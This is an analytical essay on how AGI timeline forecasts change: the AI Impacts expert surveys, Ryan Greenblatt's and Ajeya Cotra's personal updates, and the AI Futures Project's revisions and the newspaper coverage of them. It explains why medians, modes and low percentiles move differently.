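| All occupations by 2030 | 2–3% | about 5% | 2–3 |
| All occupations by 2050 | 10% | about 19% | 9 |

The published years are rounded, so any of these figures could be off by a percentage point or two. The 2030 figures for occupations are the least reliable, because both curves are still below their first published point in that year.

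Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast chance that machines can do every task by 2030 rose by about half, though the 10% year moved only two years earlier. The chance that they can do every occupation by 2050 nearly doubled. These changes in probability are probably more useful for planning the next few decades than the shift in the 50% year for every occupation from 2164 to 2116.

### Why occupations moved by 48 years and tasks by 13

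The 50% year moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, but the underlying change in probability was about the same. The 2022 curve for tasks rose 40 points in the 31 years from 2029 to 2060, or 1.3 points a year. At that pace, 13 years comes to 17 points, so the curve stood at about 33% in 2047, the year in which the 2023 curve reaches 50%. The 2022 curve for occupations took 114 years, from 2050 to 2164, to rise the same 40 points, or 0.35 points a year. At that pace, 48 years also comes to 17 points.

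These gains are averages over long stretches, and both curves probably flatten as they rise, so the true gains are likely somewhat smaller. Log-logistic curves give 13 points for tasks and 14 for occupations, again almost equal.

By the slope rule, a change of one percentage point in probability corresponded to a shift in the median of about nine months for tasks and almost three years for occupations. The occupations median moved further because its curve was flatter, not because respondents to that question had become three or four times more impressed by AI than respondents to the tasks question.

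Something similar may explain why the survey's narrower milestones hardly moved. Both rounds asked about 32 specific feats, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel or winning the Putnam mathematics competition. Their 50% years came forward by 1.0 year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. In 2023 respondents expected most of these feats within ten years, and a curve that rises from near zero to 50% in under a decade must be steep. But steepness can't fully explain the result, since it doesn't account for the 11 milestones that moved later. Respondents may have learned something about AI in general from ChatGPT without learning much about, say, robots running 5-kilometre races.

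### From 2016 to 2023 the two percentiles moved in opposite directions

Over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, the 10% and 50% years moved in opposite directions. For tasks, the 50% year moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% year moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. For occupations, the 50% year moved 22 years earlier and the 10% year moved one year later.

The passage of time explains most of the apparent rise in researchers' doubt about the near term, which accompanied an apparent rise in confidence about the long term. On the 2016 curve for tasks, machines had a 7% or 8% chance of reaching the milestone by 2023, and they didn't reach it. A forecaster who kept that curve and only ruled out the years that had passed would have spread this probability over the years still to come, which would move the 10% date to about 2030. The 2023 respondents gave 2027, which is later than the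 2016 date but about three years earlier than an unchanged opinion implied.

The same calculation for 2022 gives a 10% year of 2029 or 2030, and the survey's actual figure was 2029. So the four-year delay in the 10% year between 2016 and 2022 is about what one would expect if nobody's view of the near term had changed.

This correction matters most for low percentiles. A forecast's 10% year is often only a few years off, so if a few years pass without AGI, much of that 10% is ruled out. From 2022 to 2023 the effect is only about a year, so it distorts that comparison less.

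### What the confidence band measures

Grace and colleagues draw their pooled curves with a shaded 95% confidence band. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average curve, given that only some researchers answered. A reader could easily mistake it for the range of dates within which AGI will probably arrive, or for the range of opinion among researchers.

The band comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a new random sample from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the pooled curve. The band contains the middle 95% of the resulting curves. It gets thinner with more respondents, even if they disagree just as much, which is why the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 band. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that respondents' predictions did not converge. Adamczewski plotted the band that would contain 95% of the individual curves, and it covers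 almost the whole chart.

The change at 50% is larger than sampling error. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who had to name a year for a 50% chance. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends, so a few answers of "never" don't dominate the result. The average fell by 12.5 years for tasks (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for occupations (95% interval 13 to 62).

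The occupations interval is so wide partly because only 202 people gave usable answers to that question in 2022, and partly because the curve rises by only 0.35 points a year. Probabilities that average 50% can have a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so the average of 202 of them has a 95% margin of at most about 7 points either way. On this curve, 7 points is 20 years, so the 2022 date of 2164 could have been a couple of decades off because of who happened to reply.

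The published tests cover only the 50% answers. A similar worst-case calculation suggests that the 10% change for tasks is also larger than sampling error. For 2029, the 2022 curve is at 10% and the 2023 curve is at about 15%. With 461 respondents in one round and 1,714 in the other, sampling error in that difference is at most about 3 points either way.

The band covers only sampling error. It does not include the effect of the question form, bias in who chose to reply, or the change in who was invited. The 2022 round invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added four more venues. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers from the old and new venues. The 50% years differed by about three months for tasks and six years for occupations, too little to account for the shifts of 13 and 48 years, respectively.

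### Whether the shift survives median pooling

There is no published median-pooled curve for 2022 to compare with Adamczewski's, which uses only the 2023 answers. Indirect evidence suggests that the shift at 50% would remain under median pooling. In 2023, mean and median pooling gave similar 50% years for each wording. Yuen's test, which discards the extreme answers, found a fall of 12.5 years, close to the 13 years in the pooled curves, so a handful of extreme answers can't have produced the shift.

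The effect of median pooling on the early tail is harder to predict, because the median can miss a change of mind within a minority. The median-pooled curve would show much of the rise in the chance of AGI by 2030 if the rise came from people in the middle, but little of it if the rise came mostly from people who already expected AGI soon. The pooled figures can't settle which happened, but Adamczewski's code is open source and the answers from both rounds are public, so someone could do the calculation.

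### Comparing later rounds

AI Impacts' 2024 round extends the series, but Adamczewski's recommendations could mislead anyone who compares it with earlier rounds. AI Impacts planned to use the new code on future rounds. Adamczewski's merged, median-pooled headline year for 2023 was 2073. A journalist who compared a date calculated that way with the published 2047 would report a 26-year delay even if every respondent had given the same answers as before. The comparison is valid only if both rounds are processed with the same code and settings.

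Other surveys don't fit into the table above. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is close to ESPAI's 2047, but the forecast excludes physical work and is conditional on such AI arriving this century.

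## Ryan Greenblatt's updates, 2025–2026: probability before 2029 against the median year

A shift in one person's forecast should be easier to interpret than a shift between two surveys, because no answers are pooled and the respondent stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has publicly revised a forecast for the full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D) several times since the start of 2025. Greenblatt later defined full automation as the point where firing every human in the field would slow progress by only about 5%.

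On 20 August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, lowered the probability of this by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. Greenblatt published only those four probabilities, and the other figures in this table are calculated from them using a straight line through the two points on each curve. The line for the new curve is extended a few months past the start of 2033 to reach the median.

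| | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 10 points lower, odds down 47% |
| Chance from 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% | 5 points higher |
| Chance before 2033 | 50% | 45% | 5 points lower, odds down 18% |
| Lower quartile | January 2029 | May 2030 | 16 months later |
| Median year | January 2033 | September 2033 | 8 months later |

Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation before 2029 by 10 percentage points, moving half of that to the next four years and half beyond 2033. A forecast covering only the US presidential term that begins in January 2029 would therefore have shown full automation becoming more likely. Greenblatt's subtitle instead reported the chance of AGI before 2029, the statistic that had changed most.

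The 8-month shift in the median is the least certain figure, because it assumes that the cumulative probability keeps rising by 7.5 points a year after 2033. If the rise slows to 5 points a year, the median shifts by a year, and if it slows to 2.5 points, the median shifts by two years.

### Why the evidence bore mainly on the years before 2029

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought progress might be very fast that year because AI companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He thought this might push the time horizon to eight hours by August, but it didn't. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer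 run. Greenblatt suspected that the release of OpenAI's o3 model had caused a one-time bump, though, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

Greenblatt's path to full automation of AI R&D starts with AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time. To get there by the start of 2028, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 25%. Going from there to AI that can do all research engineering would probably take about two more years, and full automation would follow three months to a year and a half later. Even if AI could do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, only a year would remain to complete the other two steps before 2029.

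If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 170 days, AI will master month-long tasks in about four years, in the second half of 2029. Adding two years for research engineering and about ten months for the final stretch gives a date in 2032. Many scenarios that miss the 2029 deadline therefore still meet the 2033 one, so losing the fastest scenarios lowers the probability for 2033 by less.

Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise the 2033 probability. Progress in 2025 had at least kept up with the trend, which made it less likely that AI would level off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt judged that this didn't outweigh the disappointment about speed, but it partly offsets the fall in the 2033 probability. It does little for the probability before 2029, because reaching AGI by then would take faster progress than the trend.

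The passing of time explains very little of the change. Eight months had passed without full automation, but the original curve can't have had much probability in those months. Even if it had 2 percentage points there, ruling them out would lower the probability before 2029 only from 25% to 23.5%.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into the release of a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied that most of the update came from the year as a whole, and that the release had only prompted the write-up.

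### Two versions of the starting point

By December 2025 Greenblatt had posted a short note because some people thought these timeline views had shifted a lot, when Greenblatt thought they had changed only moderately. The note gave years instead of probabilities, so readers can compare the two accounts of what is meant to be the same forecast.

| | August post | Later note |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile at the start of 2025 | January 2029 | July 2028 |
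| Lower quartile after the update | May 2030 | July 2030 |
| Shift | 16 months | 24 months |
| Median at the start of 2025 | January 2033 | January 2032 |
| Median after the update | September 2033 | January 2034 |
| Shift | 8 months | 24 months |

The two accounts give nearly the same endpoint for the forecast but different starting points. The median shifts 16 months more in the later note, and 12 of those months come from the earlier starting date.

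The accounts also differ on which part of the curve moved. In the August figures, the lower quartile moves twice as far as the median, which fits the argument about the early tail. In the later note, both move exactly two years, as if the middle of the curve had shifted later without changing shape.

Greenblatt warned that he had partly reconstructed the note's starting figures from an earlier comment, and that he might not have given those numbers for that exact milestone at the time. The August figures were also from memory, describing what he had thought eight months before. An error in a remembered baseline changes the measured shift by the same amount. The two remembered medians are 12 months apart, more than the 8-month shift that the August figures imply.

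The disagreement is smaller when measured in probability. The August version of the starting curve reaches about 44% by January 2032, while the later note puts it at 50% by then. This six-point gap is small for a forecaster who gives figures such as "around 25%" and "around 50%". If each of the four August probabilities was rounded to the nearest 5 points, the chance before 2033 could have fallen by 0 to 10 points, and the median could have moved by 0 to about 16 months.

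The probability before 2029 depends less on the choice of baseline. Linear interpolation between the note's figures gives a fall from about 29% to about 14%, or roughly half. The August figures give a fall from 25% to 15%, or two-fifths.

Greenblatt's note also gave dates for a milestone weaker than full automation, AI that speeds up AI R&D as much as if every employee ran ten times faster. The median for that milestone was January 2032, the same as the reconstructed start-of-year median for full automation. A reader who mixed up the two milestones would have concluded that nothing had changed.

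Greenblatt wrote the note partly to record these views, though he worried that it would anchor him to old numbers. He also suggested that the 25th percentile year might matter more than the median.

### The reversal in spring 2026

In April 2026 the forecast swung back. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. (SWE stands for software engineering, and the end of 2028 is the same deadline as the start of 2029.)

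Several new models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the AI could easily check its own work against tests. He had expected AI's time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times longer. He also now expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

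This evidence was also relevant to the early tail of Greenblatt's forecast. In August, he had written that most routes to full automation before 2028 required a trend-breaking breakthrough, and had given only a 10–15% chance that time horizons would start growing much faster than a steady doubling before AI could do month-long tasks. By April, he thought this was already happening on easily checked software tasks, where an AI that can spot and fix its mistakes can keep going almost indefinitely.

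The ordinary trend accounts for much less of the update. When one reader projected it forward, reliable month-long tasks arrived only about six months earlier than in the August post. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress, more help from AI with AI research, and an earlier departure from steady doubling.

Other evidence favored longer timelines. AI still showed poor judgment on tasks without clear tests, and Greenblatt noted that most AI R&D is not easy to check. The published probabilities mostly leave out the possibility that governments act aggressively to slow AI down.

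Part of the apparent rise comes from a change of milestone. The April post switched to "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. This is a lower bar than full automation because humans could still add something. Greenblatt gave 30% for parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for full automation. Comparing August's 15% with April's 30% therefore overstates the rise by 4 points. The probability of full automation rose from 15% to 26%, which doubles the odds.

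The median needs the same care. Greenblatt put the median for parity in early 2031. A comment on another group's update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), gives early 2031 as the median for full automation, with a 25th percentile of mid-2028. The comment is almost certainly Greenblatt's, because a reader asked in reply about "your post GPT-5 update". The commenter soon withdrew the figures as not quite accurate, having moved towards slightly longer timelines.

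Full automation is the harder milestone, so its median must fall after the median for parity. If the two curves are still 4 points apart in 2031, the median for full automation falls around the middle of that year. This estimate allows a comparison over the whole period. In this table, "about" marks calculated figures.

| Full automation of AI R&D | Chance before 2029 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
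| Start of 2025, as given in August | 25% | January 2033 |
| Start of 2025, as reconstructed later | about 29% | January 2032 |
| August 2025 | 15% | about September 2033 |
| April 2026 | 26% | about mid-2031 |

Greenblatt's probability before 2029 fell by 10 points or more, then returned to roughly where it began. His median moved later by less than a year on the August figures, then earlier by more than two years. It ended six to eighteen months earlier than at the start of 2025, depending on which memory of early 2025 is right. Judged by the 2029 probability alone, his view in April 2026 was much the same as fifteen months before, although his median had moved closer.

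Greenblatt said these numbers were unstable on reflection and that another week of thought had changed them moderately. He still reported them to about the nearest percentage point because he thought rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would probably make the forecasts slightly worse.

### The gap between two medians

The gap between two median dates can also mislead readers about the expected wait between the events. In the April post, Greenblatt's median date for AI that matches or beats top human experts at practically all cognitive work is about 3.5 years after the median date for AI R&D parity. But if parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the wait between the two is only about 1.75 years.

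An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, so each has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is 7. Subtracting the first stage's median from the median total gives 5 years for the second stage, but its median is 2. Each stage can run much longer than its median but not much shorter, and the total is more likely to include a long delay than either stage alone.

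Greenblatt adds that the stages are probably linked. Early parity would suggest that AI is progressing quickly, so the next step should be quicker too.

### How long the April figures lasted

The April forecast is probably out of date. In November 2026 METR reported that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI itself was now the main reason for the pace. Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this would require AI to be making the company's researchers about ten times faster. Greenblatt had expected research engineering to be perhaps two times faster by early 2027, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

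In the title of another 2026 post, Greenblatt promises to shorten his timelines radically if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's staff four times more productive. The post is in the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* After the METR report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

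### Ajeya Cotra's 2022 update

Ajeya Cotra had published both kinds of figure four years earlier, when she was an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 she had published a long report that estimated the date by comparing the computation needed to train AI with the computation done by brains. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, compared her new view with that report:

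| Probability of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 |

In Cotra's update, the median moved by more years than the early percentiles, whereas in Greenblatt's August figures it moved by fewer. But the chance by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, while the chance by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%. Cotra calculated that the odds had tripled for 2036 and risen by half for 2050, so the evidence again changed the odds more for the earlier date. The later percentiles moved by the most years because the cumulative probability curve is flatter there.

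Zach Stein-Perlman shared Cotra's post on a forum for effective altruists under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). The title originally included the word "median", but it was too long for the front page, so Stein-Perlman moved the word into the text. A reader suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would think Cotra considered the world safe until 2040.

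The new curve climbs by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s, and several readers thought the drop too sudden. Cotra replied that spending on AI training was rising too fast to last, so each year's chance should fall once the boom ended. She conceded that the numbers might change if she thought about them more.

The kink in Cotra's curve falls exactly at her median, so equal changes in probability move the median by different amounts. Raising the whole curve by 5 points would move the median about 16 months earlier, while lowering it by 5 points would move the median five years later. Headlines based on the median would therefore make a small rise in doubt look almost four times as large as an equal rise in confidence.

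Unlike Greenblatt, Cotra had a published baseline, though she recalled that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. Her picture of the milestone had since changed. She first thought transformative AI would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because that would quickly lead to the rest. She put this lower bar first in a list of reasons ordered roughly by importance. Readers can use Greenblatt's footnote to subtract the 4 points that came from changing milestones, but they can't tell how much of Cotra's ten-year shift came from lowering the bar, because she gave no new date for the old one.

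## The AI Futures Project, 2025–2026: the most likely year against the median year

Greenblatt and Cotra each compared an old median with a new one, but around the turn of 2026 several newspapers reported a change in the AI Futures Project's forecast by comparing an old modal year with a figure that was neither a mode nor anyone's median. The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year.

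The group gives separate dates for several milestones, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and later posts define roughly as follows:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
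| Expert-beating AI (the group's definition of AGI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### Why the authors chose 2027

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and changing the date would have been annoying.

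The annoyance of moving the date seems to have mattered at least as much as which year was most likely. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. A co-author gave another account in reply to a reader's question under Ord's *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team based the date on Kokotajlo's view alone because it wanted one person to have the final say. The others went along because they found 2027 plausible and close to their own most likely scenario.

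Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031. He expected AI to be able to do all the coding in 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 medians from the two versions of the group's model, because he suspected the models were missing something. He then added a year to get from coding to AGI. But he told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Both can be true because AGI forecasts have long tails of later dates, which pull the median several years past the most likely year.

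Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which implies about a one in five chance of things going at least that quickly. The reader who commented on Ord's essay thought the authors should have picked 2029 or 2030, and that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". The reader argued that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would conclude that the forecasters were always wrong. The co-author replied that a mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Alexander's description puts 2027 just inside that range. The authors said openly that their medians were later, but the title gave only 2027.

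Choosing the most likely outcome is also awkward for the details of a story. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story made up of the most likely outcome for every month would leave the event out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three.

### What the newspapers compared

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could see predicted dates and change the assumptions. By default the site used Lifland's assumptions, with a note to that effect in a corner of the page.

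The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year. It then gave 2034, seven years later, as the revised prediction for superintelligence, but described a delay of about three years without explaining the difference. The three-year figure may come from Kokotajlo's remark that his prediction was now "around 2030".

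The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian had implied the authors were once confident in 2027, compared their old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters, and presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The group made the last two complaints about the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror as well. The Washington Post had also compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median. The group accepted some of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently.

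The size of the delay depends on which two figures are compared. In this table, a year given alone counts as the middle of that year when the other figure is more exact, as in the group's own graph.

| Comparison | Before | After | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3½ years |
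| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median for AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |
| Scenario's date for superintelligence and the model's date at Lifland's settings | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The second and third rows show like-for-like changes in the median. The Independent's "about three years" falls between them, so it was roughly right, even though the dates printed around it were not comparable. Subtracting one printed date from the other would give a delay two to three times too long.

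Kokotajlo's modal year moved only one year later, while his median moved two and a half years later. The gap between them grew from about one year to about two and a half, which suggests that he mostly added probability to later years. A forecaster can move a good deal of probability from the 2030s to the 2050s without changing the modal year.

Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve for expert-beating AI reaches 27% by the end of 2028, 50% in December 2030 and, on Ord's reading, about 63% by January 2033. It rises by about 12 percentage points a year from the end of 2028 to the median, then by about 6 points a year over the next two years. A newspaper could have correctly reported 2028 as his new most likely year, even though he put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of that year at only 27%.

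### Two and a half years in a longer record

The January 2026 post also gives both men's medians for earlier years, and the recent delay is small compared with the earlier declines. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, before it started to rise.

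The group had to guess the earliest of these medians from a probability by a fixed date. On Metaculus, Kokotajlo had put a 30% chance on machines matching human intelligence by 2040, which the group reads as a median of perhaps 2070. In early 2020 he raised the figure to 40%, which the group reads as a median of perhaps 2050. A ten-point rise in the probability Kokotajlo stated thus became a twenty-year shift in the median, and the size of that shift depends on the assumed shape of the probability curve after 2040.

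### One run at median parameters

The 2034 date came from running the model once with every assumption at its median value. These assumptions include how fast AI's time horizon is doubling and how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder. Lifland and Kokotajlo each gave a range for every assumption. A full forecast uses Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly pick a random value from each range and calculate the arrival date. Half of the simulations reach the milestone by the median date.

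A single run at median parameters gives one date and no spread. It can also differ from the median of the simulated dates. Suppose that AI reaches a milestone after its time horizon has doubled 4, 6 or 16 more times, and that each doubling takes 4, 6 or 12 months. If all the values are equally likely and the two numbers are unrelated, there are nine equally likely waiting times, in months:

| | 4 months each | 6 months each | 12 months each |
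|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 16 | 24 | 48 |
| 6 doublings | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 doublings | 64 | 96 | 192 |

A single run with the median parameters, 6 doublings at 6 months each, takes 36 months. But the median of the nine waiting times is 48 months. Only four of the nine runs finish within 36 months, so under the model there is slightly less than a 50% chance of finishing by the single run's date. The medians differ because the high parameter values are further from the middle than the low ones, so one high value adds more time than one low value saves.

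The two results would agree if the model had one uncertain input and a higher value always meant a later date. They would also agree here if the inputs always moved together, so that 4 doublings went with 4 months each, 6 with 6, and 16 with 12. The three possible waits would then be 16, 36 and 192 months, with a median of 36. The AI Futures Model links only some of its inputs this way, so finding the size of the gap requires running the simulations.

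In the case the newspapers reported, the single run at Lifland's median parameters put superintelligence in 2034, probably about two years before the median of the simulations. Lifland's own median for expert-beating AI was January 2035, which he said was a year and a half earlier than the model's output. That would put the output in mid-2036. Superintelligence can't arrive before expert-beating AI, so its median in the simulations must be at least that late. This assumes that he was comparing his view with the simulations, and that the model hadn't changed much in the weeks between.

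The date from a single run at median parameters also depends heavily on one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) proposes a rival model partly because of the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to this parameter. Changing it could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

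### Why the new model gave later dates

The AI Futures Project published a fair comparison of its 2025 model with its new one. Both models used Lifland's median parameters to forecast the superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder to reach than the Automated Coder. The 2025 model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and September 2028 if it isn't. The new model gave December 2031, which is three to five years later.

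*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year version of the shift. About two years came from expecting AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised estimates of other numbers, mostly to do with time horizons, added the remaining year. Only about 0.6 years of the five came from AI progressing more slowly than the authors had expected.

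Most of the difference between the models came from fixing and extending the calculations, which is little evidence of whether AI itself had slowed down. But The Independent explained the revision by quoting Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, which he wrote in November 2025, before the new model came out.

At the end of December, Kokotajlo took the model's median for the Automated Coder, 2029, and moved it to 2030 to be cautious. He then widened the curve in both directions, giving a 9% chance that things would go crazy by the end of 2026.

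### April 2026: half the delay disappears

Three months after the newspaper reports, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed most of the delay in his forecast. They moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men's medians for AI that beats experts also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at roughly mid-2029 and Lifland's at roughly mid-2033. Kokotajlo's date was about a year later than it had been when *AI 2027* came out.

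The main evidence was faster growth in AI's time horizon. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that it doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

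### August 2026: close together at 10%, decades apart at 90%

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, summed up their August changes by saying that their timelines had become slightly shorter. They published three points on each of their curves for the Automated Coder. Lifland had given the same three points in December, so his whole curve can be compared over eight months:

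| Forecast for the Automated Coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

Between December and August, Lifland's 10th percentile barely moved, while his median came forward by two and a half years and his 90th percentile by about fourteen. Even the 10th percentile reflects a shift toward earlier arrival, because eight months had passed without an Automated Coder. In December he gave a 10% chance of one arriving within eighteen months, and in August he gave the same chance of one arriving within ten. A reader comparing only the 10th percentile dates would miss this change.

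The authors' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, while their medians span more than two years and their 90th percentiles more than forty years. They still disagree about the near term. Joining the published points with straight lines gives a chance of an Automated Coder by August 2027 of about 38% for Kokotajlo, 22% for Halstead and 13% for Lifland.

Brendan Halstead's forecast shows how far a cut of about ten points in probability can move the late tail. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which moved his 90th percentile some fifteen years later, to January 2050.

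Kokotajlo's curve is so steep that a "slightly" shorter timeline means a large change in probability. His median moved by about seven months, from mid-2028 to November 2027. In August he put 40 points of probability between November 2027 and April 2030, an average of 1.4 points a month, with probably more in the early months than in the later ones. His new curve must therefore have reached about 60% by mid-2028, compared with 50% in his April forecast.

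Kokotajlo had also become more confident. The group had added two ways of estimating the date of the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave nearly the same answer as the time-horizon method, so he narrowed his curve a little. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had chosen the inputs for all three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

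### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August, the group also started assuming in all its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the authors had been assuming they didn't.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown gives earlier dates than one without that assumption. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI before some date assuming no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push AGI past that date, the overall chance is 40%. An apparent shortening between the January and August forecasts could therefore come partly from the new assumption. Nobody can say how much, because the authors hadn't all been answering the same question before.

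### November 2026: a result from the early tail

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again, mainly because METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had scheduled for five months later. In August, the group had judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

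Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave expert-beating AI, a different milestone, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Some of them therefore thought it would probably arrive later or not at all, so the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher does not mean that they all expected AGI in 2027.

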